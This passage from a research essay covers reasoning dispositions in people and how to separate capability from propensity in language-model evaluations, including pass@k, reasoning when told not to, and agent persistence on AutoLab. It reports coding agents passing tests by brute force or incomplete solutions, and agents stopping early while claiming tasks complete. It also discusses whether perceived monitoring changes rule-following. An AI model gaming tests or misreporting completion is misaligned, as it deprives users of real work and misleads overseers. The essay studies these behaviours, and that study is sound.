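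The other three tests were Wason's card problem, a base-rate task with misleading stereotypes, and a conjunction task. In the conjunction task, people read about a woman who sounds like a feminist and often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The latent variable behind these three tests correlated at 0.54 with general intelligence, so the two shared about 29% of their variance. A model that treated the latent variable and general intelligence as the same thing fitted the data much worse. The three tests still shared some variance after the researchers removed the part due to general intelligence.

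So rationality differs from intelligence by more than measurement error. But Burgoyne et al. did not measure thinking dispositions, and what the three tests share beyond intelligence may not be one of them. Knowing probability helps on two of the tests, and similar question formats may also make the scores correlate. The common factor explained 74% of the variance in the conjunction task but only 11% in the card problem, so it mostly represents reasoning about probability.

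A broader measure of rationality overlaps more with ability, as the seven combined tasks did in the early studies. Burgoyne and colleagues note that total scores on the 20-part Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking correlated at about 0.70 with scores on a short test of vocabulary and analogies, meaning the two shared 48% of their variance.

Two other papers looked for a common factor across bias tasks. Grimm and Richter (2024) found one in 299 people who took four subtests, along with factors specific to particular subtests. In the two studies reported in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, Erceg, Galić and Bubić also found a single factor, but it was weak, and they concluded that the tasks have very little in common. The factor correlated most strongly with numeracy (skill with numbers) and a questionnaire measure of actively open-minded thinking, and less strongly with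 fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and personality traits. These correlations don't show whether open-minded thinking predicts the factor beyond what ability predicts.

### Reflection or arithmetic?

The dispute over numeracy has mostly concerned the Cognitive Reflection Test. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* (Thomson and Oppenheimer, 2016) lists studies in which the test correlated with numeracy at 0.31 to 0.51. To answer the bat-and-ball question, a person must reject the intuitive answer of 10 cents and then work out the correct answer of 5 cents, so a wrong answer can come from failing at either step.

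Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, separated reflection from calculation by sorting answers into three groups: the tempting error, other errors and correct answers. Their reflection score was the share of all answers that avoided the tempting error. Their calculation score was the share of those remaining answers that were correct. Someone who answered 7 cents to the bat-and-ball problem would count as reflective but poor at calculation. In two studies, the first with 1,413 people, numeric ability accounted for the test's power to predict good decisions, including consistent judgements of risk and better financial outcomes, while reflection added no predictive power.

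The reflection score in the first study had a reliability of only 0.48, and this much noise could have hidden a real effect. However, Sinayev and Peters got similar results with a model that allowed for measurement error, so low reliability is unlikely to fully explain the first study's result.

Thomson and Oppenheimer tried to solve the problem with a less mathematical test of four trick questions. One asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. The tempting answer is first, but the correct answer is second. Scores on the new test appeared to depend less on numeracy, and its questions were less familiar. In one of their online samples, 72% of participants had already seen at least one of the three questions on the original test. Those participants averaged 1.9 correct answers on it, compared with 1.3 for the others.

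Scores on cognitive reflection tests still depend on ability when the numbers are removed, though. *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* (Otero, Salgado and Moscoso, 2022) pooled earlier studies, with up to 20,307 people for a single correlation. General intelligence and numerical ability together explained 69% of the variance in cognitive reflection. It found no evidence of a separate reflection factor, and the results were similar for verbal and numerical versions of the test. *A reflection on cognitive reflection* (Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić, 2020) compared the original test with a numeracy test that has no tempting wrong answers. Largely the same traits accounted for performance on both, which suggests that the tempting answers contribute less to what the original test measures than its inventor supposed.

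The best test so far is *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), a joint study of 4,407 people by researchers who disagreed about the issue. Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel had argued that the reflection test is only a mathematics test, while Shane Frederick, who devised it, and Kahneman thought otherwise. The four designed the study with Andrew Meyer. Everyone took an eight-question reflection test and eight mathematics questions that were similarly difficult but had no dominant tempting wrong answer. The two scores correlated at 0.75, or 0.88 after correction for measurement error.

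The researchers used both scores to predict four outcomes: numeracy; a combined measure of beliefs about evolution, religion, the paranormal and the depth of meaningless aphorisms; preferences about risk and delay; and performance on trick questions that required little or no mathematics. They then addressed Kahneman's old warning by replacing the mathematics score with an estimate of the score from a perfectly reliable test. The table shows their regression coefficients converted into shares of variance. The last column is approximate and assumes that the two tests are equally reliable.

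| Outcome | Gain from the reflection test over the mathematics score | Gain over the corrected mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | 2% | 0.1% |
| Beliefs | 4% | 2% |
| Risk and delay preferences | 2% | 1.5% |
| Trick questions with little mathematics | 9% | 6% |

The gain for numeracy almost vanished, as expected if the reflection test had only been measuring mathematical ability that the other test missed. The other gains shrank but remained. They are conservative estimates, because the researchers corrected only the mathematics score. Correcting both scores raises them to about 4% for beliefs, 3% for preferences and 10% for trick questions.

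The meta-analysis and the joint study reach opposite conclusions about whether reflection is a separate trait, but their numbers are fairly close. In the joint study, the correlation of 0.88 implies that the reflection and mathematics tests share about 77% of their reliable variance. In the meta-analysis, ability explained 69% of the variance in reflection. Both leave roughly a quarter to a third unexplained. The joint study is more informative about that remainder because it shows that some of it predicts other things, although the largest gain in prediction was for another set of trick questions.

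Meyer and colleagues also told participants which answers were wrong and let them try again, much like asking Slip to reread its work. The average on the reflection test rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight, so people corrected fewer than a quarter of their errors. Some may not have tried very hard the second time, but most of the errors still look more like Gap's than Slip's. The new scores were also more like mathematics scores, in that they predicted numeracy better than the first scores did but were worse at predicting preferences about risk and delay. Whether people noticed their own errors evidently carried some information, which was lost once the researchers pointed the errors out.

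High scorers on the reflection test also do better on problems that don't invite a wrong first answer. In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, Glöckner and Jekel (2026) gave 249 people 250 choices that required combining several uncertain clues, none designed to mislead. People with higher reflection scores chose more rationally. The same model of decision-making fitted high and low scorers, but high scorers seemed to apply the process more consistently. This is hard to explain if the test measures only a habit of distrusting first answers.

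Employers and universities gain little in practice from measuring cognitive reflection as well as general mental ability. In *Cognitive reflection and general mental ability as predictors of job performance*, Salgado, Otero and Moscoso (2019) found across four samples that reflection predicted grades and ratings from job assessment centres about as well as mental ability did. Adding reflection to a prediction that already used mental ability improved it only slightly.

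### Grit and conscientiousness

A disposition can also duplicate another disposition. In 2007, Angela Duckworth and colleagues introduced a grit questionnaire that asks whether people persevere and keep the same interests over long periods. They reported that grit did not rise with IQ and that it explained 4% of the variance, on average, in measures of success such as education and staying on at a military academy. Grit also predicted success after accounting for IQ and conscientiousness, the personality trait of being organised, dependable and hard-working.

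In *Much Ado About Grit* (2017), a meta-analysis of 88 samples with nearly 67,000 people, Marcus Credé and two colleagues disputed that grit was a new trait. After correction for measurement error, grit correlated at 0.84 with conscientiousness, almost as closely as the reflection test does with mathematics. It correlated at only about 0.18 with academic performance, explaining about 3% of the variance. The items about perseverance predicted performance better than those about consistent interests, and still predicted it after the researchers controlled for conscientiousness. Grit therefore looks mostly like conscientiousness, though perseverance may add a little.

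Ordinary regression can easily make such a duplicate look new. Westfall and Yarkoni reanalysed data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did things like chewing gum or borrowing money. Each questionnaire had its own conscientiousness scale, and in theory both scales measure the same trait. In ordinary regressions, each scale seemed to add to the other's prediction of many of the behaviours. In a structural equation model that allowed for measurement error, this almost never happened.

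### Questionnaires and what remains

Researchers measure grit, conscientiousness and actively open-minded thinking (AOT) by asking people about themselves. People who flatter themselves on one questionnaire will probably do so on the next, so scores can correlate even if the behaviour does not. Stanovich and Toplak accept that this risk grows as researchers use AOT scales to study misinformation and civic attitudes, where the outcome is often another set of opinions.

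Stanovich and Toplak's main reply is that AOT scales also predict performance on heuristics-and-biases problems, which have correct answers that a flattering self-description does not help anyone find. They attribute this success to cognitive decoupling, which they think modern life increasingly requires. But Stanovich classes the capacity to sustain decoupling as an ability, so this explanation brings the scale closer to a measure of ability. Burgoyne et al. predict that control of attention, measured with tasks such as looking away from a flashing asterisk, will account for some of what disposition questionnaires now explain.

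Burgoyne et al. cite a 2008 study led by West in which a combined score for thinking dispositions explained 3% of the variance in rational thinking beyond what SAT scores explained, close to the 2% that the questionnaires added in the study of 346 students. Measurement error could account for part of either figure. It produced a spurious gain of 1% in the worked example, which assumed a correlation of 0.5 between disposition and ability. With a correlation of 0.3 and everything else unchanged, the spurious gain would be only about 0.3%. Unless the questionnaires overlap heavily with ability, random error in the ability tests probably accounts for less than half of the 2% or 3%. The rest may still partly reflect abilities that those tests did not cover, especially numeracy.

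Open-minded thinking therefore probably still independently predicts reasoning, explaining perhaps 1% to 3% of the variance. Cognitive reflection explains about 2% of the variance in beliefs and preferences beyond what well-measured mathematical ability explains, and about 6% for problems that resemble the reflection test. The only evidence for perseverance is that adding it to conscientiousness slightly improves predictions of academic performance.

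If ability already explains 30% of the variance in performance and a disposition explains another 3%, the correlation between disposition and performance among equally able people is about 0.2. Adding the disposition shrinks the typical error in predicting any one person's score by only about 2%. By Westfall and Yarkoni's estimates, reliably detecting a partial correlation of 0.2 takes about 400 people if the ability test has a reliability of 0.8 and overlaps heavily with the disposition. Samples of language models are often much smaller.

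## What capability and propensity mean for a language model

Researchers studying human thinking dispositions mostly disagreed about the size of their effects. They accepted that a student might be able to do a sum and still fail to check it. Applying this distinction to a language model needs an argument, because it is not obvious what it means to say that a program could have done something it did not do. Voudouris and colleagues answer by treating capabilities and propensities as dispositions in the philosophical sense, meaning facts about what a system would do under given conditions.

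### Properties that show only under the right conditions

The standard example of a disposition is fragility. A wine glass is fragile even when it is not breaking, because it would probably break if someone struck it hard enough. Fragility concerns an event that may never happen, so we can't see it the way we see that an apple is red. Similarly, a model may be able to multiply two eight-digit numbers even if nobody has ever asked it to.

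This sense of "disposition" is broader than the one psychologists use. It covers abilities as well as tendencies, so skill at arithmetic counts as a disposition, whereas "thinking disposition" and "reasoning disposition" refer only to tendencies.

One of the account's three premises is that dispositions have a causal basis, meaning that features of the system and its situation together produce the behaviour. For the glass, these are its material and the force of the blow. For a model, they are its parameters and the problem it receives. Evaluators need evidence that the causal link exists, but they don't need to know the mechanism. Without looking inside a model, for example, they can find how long a sum must be before the model starts to fail.

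Another premise is that dispositions come in degrees. The probability of a behaviour varies with the conditions, so "can" and "cannot" describe ranges of probability with no sharp border between them.

The remaining premise is that systems can be compared even if they haven't been tested in identical conditions. Benchmark scores support such comparisons poorly. Voudouris and colleagues liken a score of 62.5% to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping in eight makeshift indicators, such as a piece of chocolate and a person's hand, and reporting that five of them reacted. Hotter tea gives a higher figure, but the figure also depends on which indicators were used.

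### Demands and incentives

Voudouris and colleagues write a disposition as a conditional probability:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, π stands for the properties of the situation that affect it, and θ stands for the properties of the system. The bar means "given", so the whole expression is the chance that a system with properties θ produces behaviour v in situation π. Evaluators keep the system fixed, vary π and record how often v occurs. They cannot observe θ, so they have to infer it from the resulting curve.

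In the arithmetic example, v is a correct answer and π includes the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. These three features are demands because they change how hard the task is. Evaluators have to define them before testing, since otherwise "hard" only means "what models get wrong". Voudouris and colleagues' main objection to most item response models is that they define difficulty this way.

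To illustrate a propensity, they imagine a model under pressure to give advice it is supposed to withhold. They call this a test of honesty, though obedience to rules seems a better name. Here π includes how strongly the user justifies the request, how urgent it sounds and whether anyone seems to be monitoring the conversation. These are incentives because they change how inclined the model is to give the advice without making it harder to write. So a capability is a disposition that varies with demands, and a propensity is one that varies with incentives, whether or not the model wants anything.

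A single behaviour can depend on both capability and propensity. Suppose we ask a model to multiply pairs of numbers, and sometimes add that mistakes would have serious consequences. The figures in this example are invented.

| Length of the numbers | Plain request | Request with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 digits | 98% | 99% |
| 6 digits | 55% | 90% |
| 12 digits | 2% | 3% |

Comparing success rates down a column shows capability, and comparing them across a row shows propensity. At six digits the warning raises the success rate by 35 points without making the sums any easier, so most of the failures without it were on sums the model could do. At 12 digits the warning has almost no effect, and a careful model would look the same as a careless one. Success rates therefore reveal a propensity only on tasks of moderate difficulty, and a task that is moderately difficult for one model may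 be trivial or far too hard for another.

Voudouris and colleagues call the two families, demands and incentives, conceptually independent, but some features of a situation belong to both. A tight limit on how much a model can write is a demand because it leaves less room for working, and an incentive because it discourages a second look. The researchers accept that there may be more families and suggest time for deliberation, ambiguity and the availability of tools as candidates. They concede that nobody yet knows which features of a problem make it hard for language models, so their account is more a plan for measurement than a finished method.

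### Success if the model tried

A more familiar idea is that people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this conditional analysis to language models, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* has since taken it up.

The "if it tried" clause excludes coincidental successes. Suppose a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57", then asks for 23 + 34, and the model answers 57. The answer is right, but the model was not adding. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but largely by using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote questions on which the shortcuts failed.

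Harding and Sharadin define a model as trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. This definition does not assume that the model has a will. The model has the capability if such outputs reliably succeed under some set of background conditions, which include the prompt and the settings for generating text.

One proposed test of whether a model is trying to do a task checks how its output responds to changes in the prompt. The output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24 in an addition problem, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant, such as writing "plus" instead of "+". A model told to output 57 fails the test because its answer would not change with the numbers. Evaluators discard outputs that fail and calculate the success rate from the rest.

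This distinction between trying and succeeding separates interventions that otherwise look alike. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt get a model to try the intended task, while an instruction to reason step by step raises its chance of success when it tries. Training a model on human ratings to refuse harmful requests mostly lowers how often it tries to fulfill them. Harding and Sharadin recommend measuring this "propensity to try" when the concern is how a model will behave in practice.

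The test gives an odd result for Slip, the careless model that knows all the material. When Slip drops a minus sign, it will probably answer a reworded question differently, so the test would class the error as a non-attempt and evaluators would discard it. Nearly all the remaining answers would be correct. The resulting score may be an acceptable estimate of what Slip can do, but Slip was plainly working on the question when it made the error. The definition covers what a model is trying to do but not how hard it tries. People can try half-heartedly, and carelessness and giving up early are failures of that kind. One fix is to treat checking as a separate task and say that Slip tries to solve the problem but does not try to check the solution. On that account, a reasoning disposition is a propensity to attempt certain parts of the work.

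A different problem arises when a model cannot try to do something. Suppose that, after training, no prompt can get a model to attempt hate speech. The model might succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin can handle this case by also requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a reasonable chance of producing it. But then a model's capability depends partly on how likely it is to act, so the definition of capability includes some propensity.

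### The theory behind a score

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that a benchmark score is evidence of capability only under a theory of what capability is, and that most evaluations leave this theory unstated. They describe five theories from the testing of people, which treat Slip's careless errors quite differently.

| Theory | What it takes ability to be | Where careless errors go |
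|---|---|---|
| Classical test theory | The average score over repeated tests | They lower the ability estimate |
| Item response theory | A position on a scale, estimated along with the difficulty of the questions | They lower the ability estimate |
| Cognitive diagnosis | A list of skills, each mastered or not | Into a "slip" probability for each question |
| Bayesian skill networks | Linked skills, some of which depend on others | Into noise between skills and answers |
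| Response time models | Ability together with speed | Partly into the time spent |

Most benchmarks implicitly use classical test theory, which treats a model that slips on 40% of questions as less able. Cognitive diagnosis separates slips from missing skills, but the version Jo and Wilson give can't represent some test-takers being more careless than others. For example, the question 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. Someone who has mastered both may still get it wrong, with a fixed slip probability, and someone who lacks one of them may still get it right, with a fixed guess probability. The slip probability belongs to the question and is the same for everyone with the required skills.

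Response time models come closest to representing degrees of effort. Seconds are uninformative for a language model, since they depend heavily on hardware and network delays, so Jo and Wilson suggest measuring computation, for example by the amount of reasoning text:

log T = τ + φζ + βZ + ε

T is the amount of computation a model uses on a question, and τ is how much that question usually elicits. The model's "deliberation propensity" is ζ, and φ is how strongly that propensity affects the computation used on the question. The term βZ covers outside influences such as server load, and ε is noise. A model with a high ζ uses more computation on every question. The equation measures only the amount of computation, so a model that repeated itself for pages would appear deliberate.

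Theories also differ in how they treat prompts. Jo and Wilson define capability as an average over the natural ways of phrasing a question, whereas Harding and Sharadin look for the conditions under which each model does best. This difference resembles the old contrast between typical and maximal performance. Jo and Wilson consider no theory strictly better than the others and ask evaluators to state which one they use. Voudouris and colleagues, however, accept only theories about what causes success and failure.

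### One try and many tries

The gap between success in one try and success in any of k tries (pass@k) seems to measure unused ability. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes one-try success as typical performance and pass@k as a sign of whether retries can turn a failed task into a success.

Suppose a model solves each of three problems in about 20% of attempts. Its chance of solving a given problem at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The gap between the two rates is 69 percentage points for every problem, but the reasons for it differ from problem to problem.

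| Problem | Why one attempt in five succeeds | A change that reveals the reason | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The model picks one of five options at random | Remove the options | Near 0% |
| Five-step derivation | Each step comes out right about 72% of the time | Set one step at a time | About 72% per step |
| Long search | The model stops too early in four attempts out of five | Tell it to keep going | 100% |

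The multiple-choice gap comes from luck, the derivation gap from unreliable skill, and the search gap from habit. Only the search gap reflects a propensity in the sense used here, and we cannot identify it from the scores alone.

When there are few possible answers, luck can account for most of a model's successes. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested a model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Given 8,192 tries, the model solved every problem at least once. A program that guessed at random, with equal chances for each of 30 answers, would solve about 97% of such problems within 100 tries. Coding agents can also pass by luck, even though software tasks have no short list of answers. *AgentLens* (2026) records 122 "lucky passes" by coding agents, with patterns such as brute-force attempts and incomplete solutions. These passes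 came from 30 of 47 tasks, and ten tasks produced 63% of them.

Dragoi and colleagues prefer to count the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On five sets of mathematics problems unlike those used in training, the original model solved 15% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1% in at least four-fifths. After the most successful kind of extra training, the figures were 34% and 23%. Raising the threshold excludes lucky guesses. It also excludes problems that a model could solve but usually abandons, so it does not separate capability from propensity.

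The mix of tasks also affects the gap. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. With five tries per task, it would solve about 75% of them. An agent with a 35% chance on every task has the same one-try score but would solve 88% with five tries.

### One success in a hundred

A model that solves a problem once in 100 samples is hard to classify as capable or incapable. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) class a model as incapable of solving a problem if its chance of success is below about 2.3% and as capable if it is at least 12.5%, with a transitional zone between. The lower threshold is roughly the highest success rate that remains plausible after 128 straight failures, and the upper threshold is the rate that gives one expected success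 in eight attempts.

By this rule, a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt is incapable of solving it. Yet the model would have a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so researchers could easily see a success and still have to class it as incapable. Nor does a single success in 100 samples establish the success rate, since it is consistent with rates from about 0.03% to 5.4%, which fall on both sides of the lower threshold.

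How the answers will be used matters more than the exact success rate required to call a model capable. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts, which is useful if a program can test each answer automatically. Without such a test, users can't easily pick out the one right answer in every hundred. Harding and Sharadin note that for harmful capabilities, evaluators may worry about any success at all.

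A model can also have a low success rate on long problems because errors at each step compound. If it gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it gets all five right 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, of the time. Raising each step to 70% brings this to about 17%. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success on these longer problems correlated at 0.69 to 0.96 with the product of the success rates for the individual steps. They conclude that training created a new capability, while other researchers think such training mostly brings out capabilities the model already had.

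The arithmetic is the same whichever is right, and it also applies when the errors at each step come from carelessness, as on Slip's ten-step job. Improving accuracy at each step would show that the failure was not a separate inability to do long problems, but not whether the model lacked skill or care.

### Not checking for lack of ability

Suppose a model never checks its work, and would not recognise its errors if it did. If propensities are tendencies among the things a model can do, it is premature to conclude from this that the model lacks the disposition to check, because it cannot find its own errors. Harding and Sharadin's conditional leads to the same conclusion, since the model would fail if it tried to find its errors. Not checking might even be sensible, because rereading would use up text and change nothing.

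Checking is easier to classify when it is split into rereading an answer and finding what is wrong with it. Nearly any model can reread, so how often it does so is a propensity, whether or not it finds an error. Finding the error is a skill, and separating that skill from the tendency to look for errors takes experiments designed for the purpose. An instruction to reread raises a model's score only if the model both rereads its answers and finds errors in them. If the score doesn't rise, the model may have ignored the instruction, or it may have reread its work and found no errors. People often lack the skill of finding their errors too, as their second attempts at the Cognitive Reflection Test showed.

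### Reasoning when told not to

A model can also fail by doing too much, the opposite of slip. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, can answer without reasoning when told to. They used two benchmarks each of yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. To stop the models from reasoning, they used the setting many current models have for turning extended reasoning off or down, either alone or with further instructions. Another language model then judged whether the visible text contained an actual step of inference. Five human annotators agreed with its judgements 98.8% of the time on average.

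The table shows the share of responses with visible inference.

| Type of question | Reasoning setting off or at minimum | Also told to answer directly without any reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62% |

Lei and colleagues call this persistence "thinking inertia" and conclude that answering without reasoning is a "distinct controllable capability". On that view, a model that keeps reasoning lacks an ability, but their data support a more mixed reading.

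The strict instruction reduces visible inference in every row without changing the questions. In Voudouris and colleagues' terms, it is mainly an incentive, and the response to it is a propensity. Visible inference also depends on the task's demands. The researchers rewrote the same mathematics questions in different formats for one model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning setting off. Visible inference appeared in 87% of responses when the questions were multiple-choice, 37% when the model only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, and 90% when it had to produce the answer itself. By the definitions above, the behaviour therefore reflects both a capability and a propensity.

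The models have difficulty answering correctly without working through the problem. On open-ended questions, the strict instruction reduced accuracy by about 15 points among the five models whose reasoning setting could be turned off completely. In a harsher test on four models, Lei and colleagues began the response with "The answer is", so that the model had to continue from there. Average accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 84% to 33%. This drop somewhat overstates the loss, because the scoring counted the first answer even if the model corrected it afterwards. Still, a model that works through a problem against instructions may be putting the instruction to answer correctly ahead of the instruction to answer at once, so its behavior doesn't necessarily mean that it is unable to stop.

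The study covers only visible text. A model that outputs only an answer may have reasoned in a hidden channel or in its internal computation, so a low rate of visible reasoning does not prove that the model stopped reasoning.

### Where a disposition is partly a skill

It is easiest to tell whether a model cannot do something or simply does not do it when the missing step is simple and asking for it reveals nothing about the answer. Examples are continuing a search, rereading a draft or running an existing test. Concluding that a model cannot do something is less certain than concluding that it does not, because the evaluator may not have tried a prompt that would have worked.

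A disposition is harder to separate from capability when its description includes doing something well or at the right time. "Takes many steps before stopping" describes a tendency, and an evaluator can count the steps without knowing the answer to the problem. "Persists when progress is possible" also requires the model to tell a promising approach from an unpromising one, which is a skill. Similarly, an evaluator can count how often a model looks for objections without an answer key, but needs one to judge whether the model gave those objections the right weight.

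The qualities people value usually include this kind of judgement, and they may predict success partly because they already include some of the ability needed to succeed. The simple count is easier to separate from ability but may predict little.

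## Persistence: when an agent keeps working and when it stops

Persistence is better defined as the chance that an agent continues, given its progress so far, than as the number of steps it takes before it stops. An evaluator can then compare two agents that have reached the same point on the same task, where one continues and the other stops. Steps are easy to count, but an agent that solves a problem in three steps stops because it has finished, and one that takes sixty may just be slow.

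Even at the same point, one agent may have good ideas left to try while the other has none, and an agent with no chance of success is right to stop.

### A rule for when to stop

A simple rule shows why prospects matter. An agent should try again as long as

chance of success × value of success > cost of an attempt

Suppose success is worth $100 and each attempt costs $2. An agent with a 5% chance of succeeding on its next attempt should continue, because the attempt is worth $5 on average. An agent with a 1% chance should stop, because its next attempt is worth only $1. Both agents follow the same rule and value success equally, so they have the same disposition and behave differently only because one is better at the task.

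Greater ability can also make an agent stop sooner. Suppose two agents start out giving a task a 50% chance of being possible. If it is possible, the stronger agent has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt and the weaker one has a 10% chance. Each failure is evidence that the task is impossible, and the evidence is stronger for the agent with the higher chance of success. If both agents update by Bayes' rule and apply the stopping rule, the stronger one gives up after 10 failures and the weaker one after 14.

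An agent's disposition can be represented as a factor k by which it multiplies its chance of success before deciding whether to continue. An agent with k below 1 gives up too easily, and one with k above 1 carries on too long. An agent with k = 0.2 and a 5% chance of success behaves the same as one with k = 1 and a 1% chance, because both act as if the chance were 1%. An evaluator who knows only when the two agents stopped cannot tell them apart. Telling them apart requires a separate estimate of the chance of success, for example from making agents continue and counting how often they succeed.

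### AutoLab

*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) makes a strong claim for the importance of persistence in language models. Its benchmark has 36 engineering and research tasks, such as speeding up a sorting program or training a small language model. Each task gives the agent a working version that is far from the best possible, and 2 to 12 hours to improve it. A score of 0 means no improvement. On tasks about speed, 0.5 means matching a human-written solution that the agent cannot see, and 1 is the maximum.

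Xu and colleagues tested 17 models, running each task three times. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average score of 0.68, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.50, Kimi K2.6 at 0.46 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 0.45. It took a median of 57 steps per run, compared with 12 for Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored 0.36 and 0.35, which the researchers attribute mainly to stopping early rather than a lack of skill. Newer versions of most of these models have since been released.

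One task was to speed up attention, a central calculation in language models. The starting code took 750 milliseconds. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.6 cut this to 18 milliseconds over 44 rounds of changing the code and measuring the result. The human-written solution took 100 milliseconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 reached 50 to 80 milliseconds and then stopped improving, while Grok 4.20 ran the evaluation script once and ended its run early.

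From results like these, Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence in measuring, editing and learning from the results predicted success better than the quality of an agent's first attempt. They show that models with more steps and longer runs tended to score higher, but they give no correlation for persistence or for first attempts. A high score didn't require many steps, since Gemini came second with a median of 12. A low step count doesn't always mean that the agent gave up. In 9 of 12 runs on the graphics processor programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned for so long between actions that it ran out of time after fewer than 10 actions.

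Success may also have caused the persistence. An agent has more reason to continue when its changes keep making a program faster than when they all fail. Under the stopping rule, a high chance of success produces both long runs and high scores, even if every model has the same disposition.

The analysis of failures does not resolve this. Xu and colleagues read all 302 runs that scored zero in their main comparison of 11 models and sorted them by cause. One category, "capability gap", includes wrong answers and missing files, but also runs in which the agent gave up early without improving anything. An agent that could have done the task but quit after two steps would therefore count as incapable. Separating inability from a lack of persistence would require dividing this category further.

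### Comparing runs of the same model

*Long-Horizon Scaling*, a later study by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), provides a better test. It analyses 665 AutoLab runs by seven models, most of them newer than those in the original study. In 66% of the runs, the agent stopped by choice, typically after using about a third of the time allowed. The study compares runs of the same model on the same task at the same moment, so differences in ability between models could not affect the result.

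Agents were more likely to stop when their run had just improved, the opposite of what we would expect if success kept them working. This was because they tended to finish right after submitting work, whether or not the work was an improvement. Once Zheng and colleagues accounted for the time since the last submission, neither recent improvement nor the current score predicted stopping. In 87% of the runs that agents ended themselves, they claimed in their final message that the task was complete. They mentioned time in only 3%.

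Success therefore doesn't seem to make any one model's runs longer, though it might still explain why some models work longer than others. The agents also don't seem to follow anything like the stopping rule, which would make them more willing to continue when they had more to gain.

To find out whether agents stopped too soon, the researchers compared each run that ended early with runs of the same model on the same task that were still going and had scores within 5 points (out of 100). By the deadline, the continuing runs had gained another 4.8 points on average, and 7.2 on FrontierSWE, a software engineering benchmark with nine models. This comparison is close to the separate estimate of prospects needed to apply the stopping rule. But it is observational, and some agents may have continued because they had a promising idea. Matching runs more closely on AutoLab, including by recent gains,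 still left a difference of 4.7 to 8.4 points.

Zheng and colleagues also separate how long each model worked from how fast it improved. The table shows the points each model gained after the first 5% of the time allowed, per unit of time allowed and then per unit of time worked.

| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median share of time used | Gain per time allowed (rank) | Gain per time worked (rank) |
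|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 (1) | 64.7 (5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 (2) | 59.9 (6) |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 49.1 (3) | 71.5 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 (4) | 78.6 (3) |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 43.5 (5) | 59.6 (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 (6) | 122.8 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 (7) | 118.6 (2) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 improved fastest while they worked but gained least overall, because they usually stopped after about a fifth of the time allowed. Part of their speed comes from stopping early, since the easiest improvements tend to come first. Among all the models over the same early period, from 5% to 20% of the time allowed, Gemini still improved fastest and GPT-5.5 third fastest. A single AutoLab score therefore combines how fast a model improves with how long it keeps working, and these models differ greatly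 on both.

The results support a weaker version of the original claim. Models that work longer gain more from the same time limit, and many agents stop when similar runs could still improve. But gain after the first 5% of the time does not measure the first attempt, so nobody has yet shown that persistence predicts success better than first attempts do. With only seven models, any correlation between their behaviours would also be very uncertain.

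To decide well when to keep working, an agent needs information it usually lacks. Zheng and colleagues calculate the value of another step as the chance of an improvement times its likely size, minus the cost. A long stretch without progress lowered the chance of an improvement but did not make the next one smaller. Its size depended on how far the run was below other runs on the same task. On AutoLab, when a run was 10 points behind other runs of the same model, its next improvement was about 6.5 points larger. An agent working alone cannot see those other runs, so it may not know whether it is stuck far below the best possible result or close to it.

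### Persistence supplied by the harness

The harness can change how long an agent works and therefore its score. Xu and colleagues ran four models on 25 of the AutoLab tasks in three harnesses. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in pi-mono, a lightweight harness, and 0.64 in a modified version of mini-swe-agent. This 0.43 difference is slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst of the 11 models in the main comparison, which used all 36 tasks.

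The researchers had modified mini-swe-agent because models in the original version tended to submit too early. They told the agent not to submit at the first opportunity and to keep improving its work until it had used a meaningful share of its time or matched the human-written solution. Kimi's higher score came with far more work, as its average cost per run rose from $0.40 in pi-mono to $2.05 in the modified agent.

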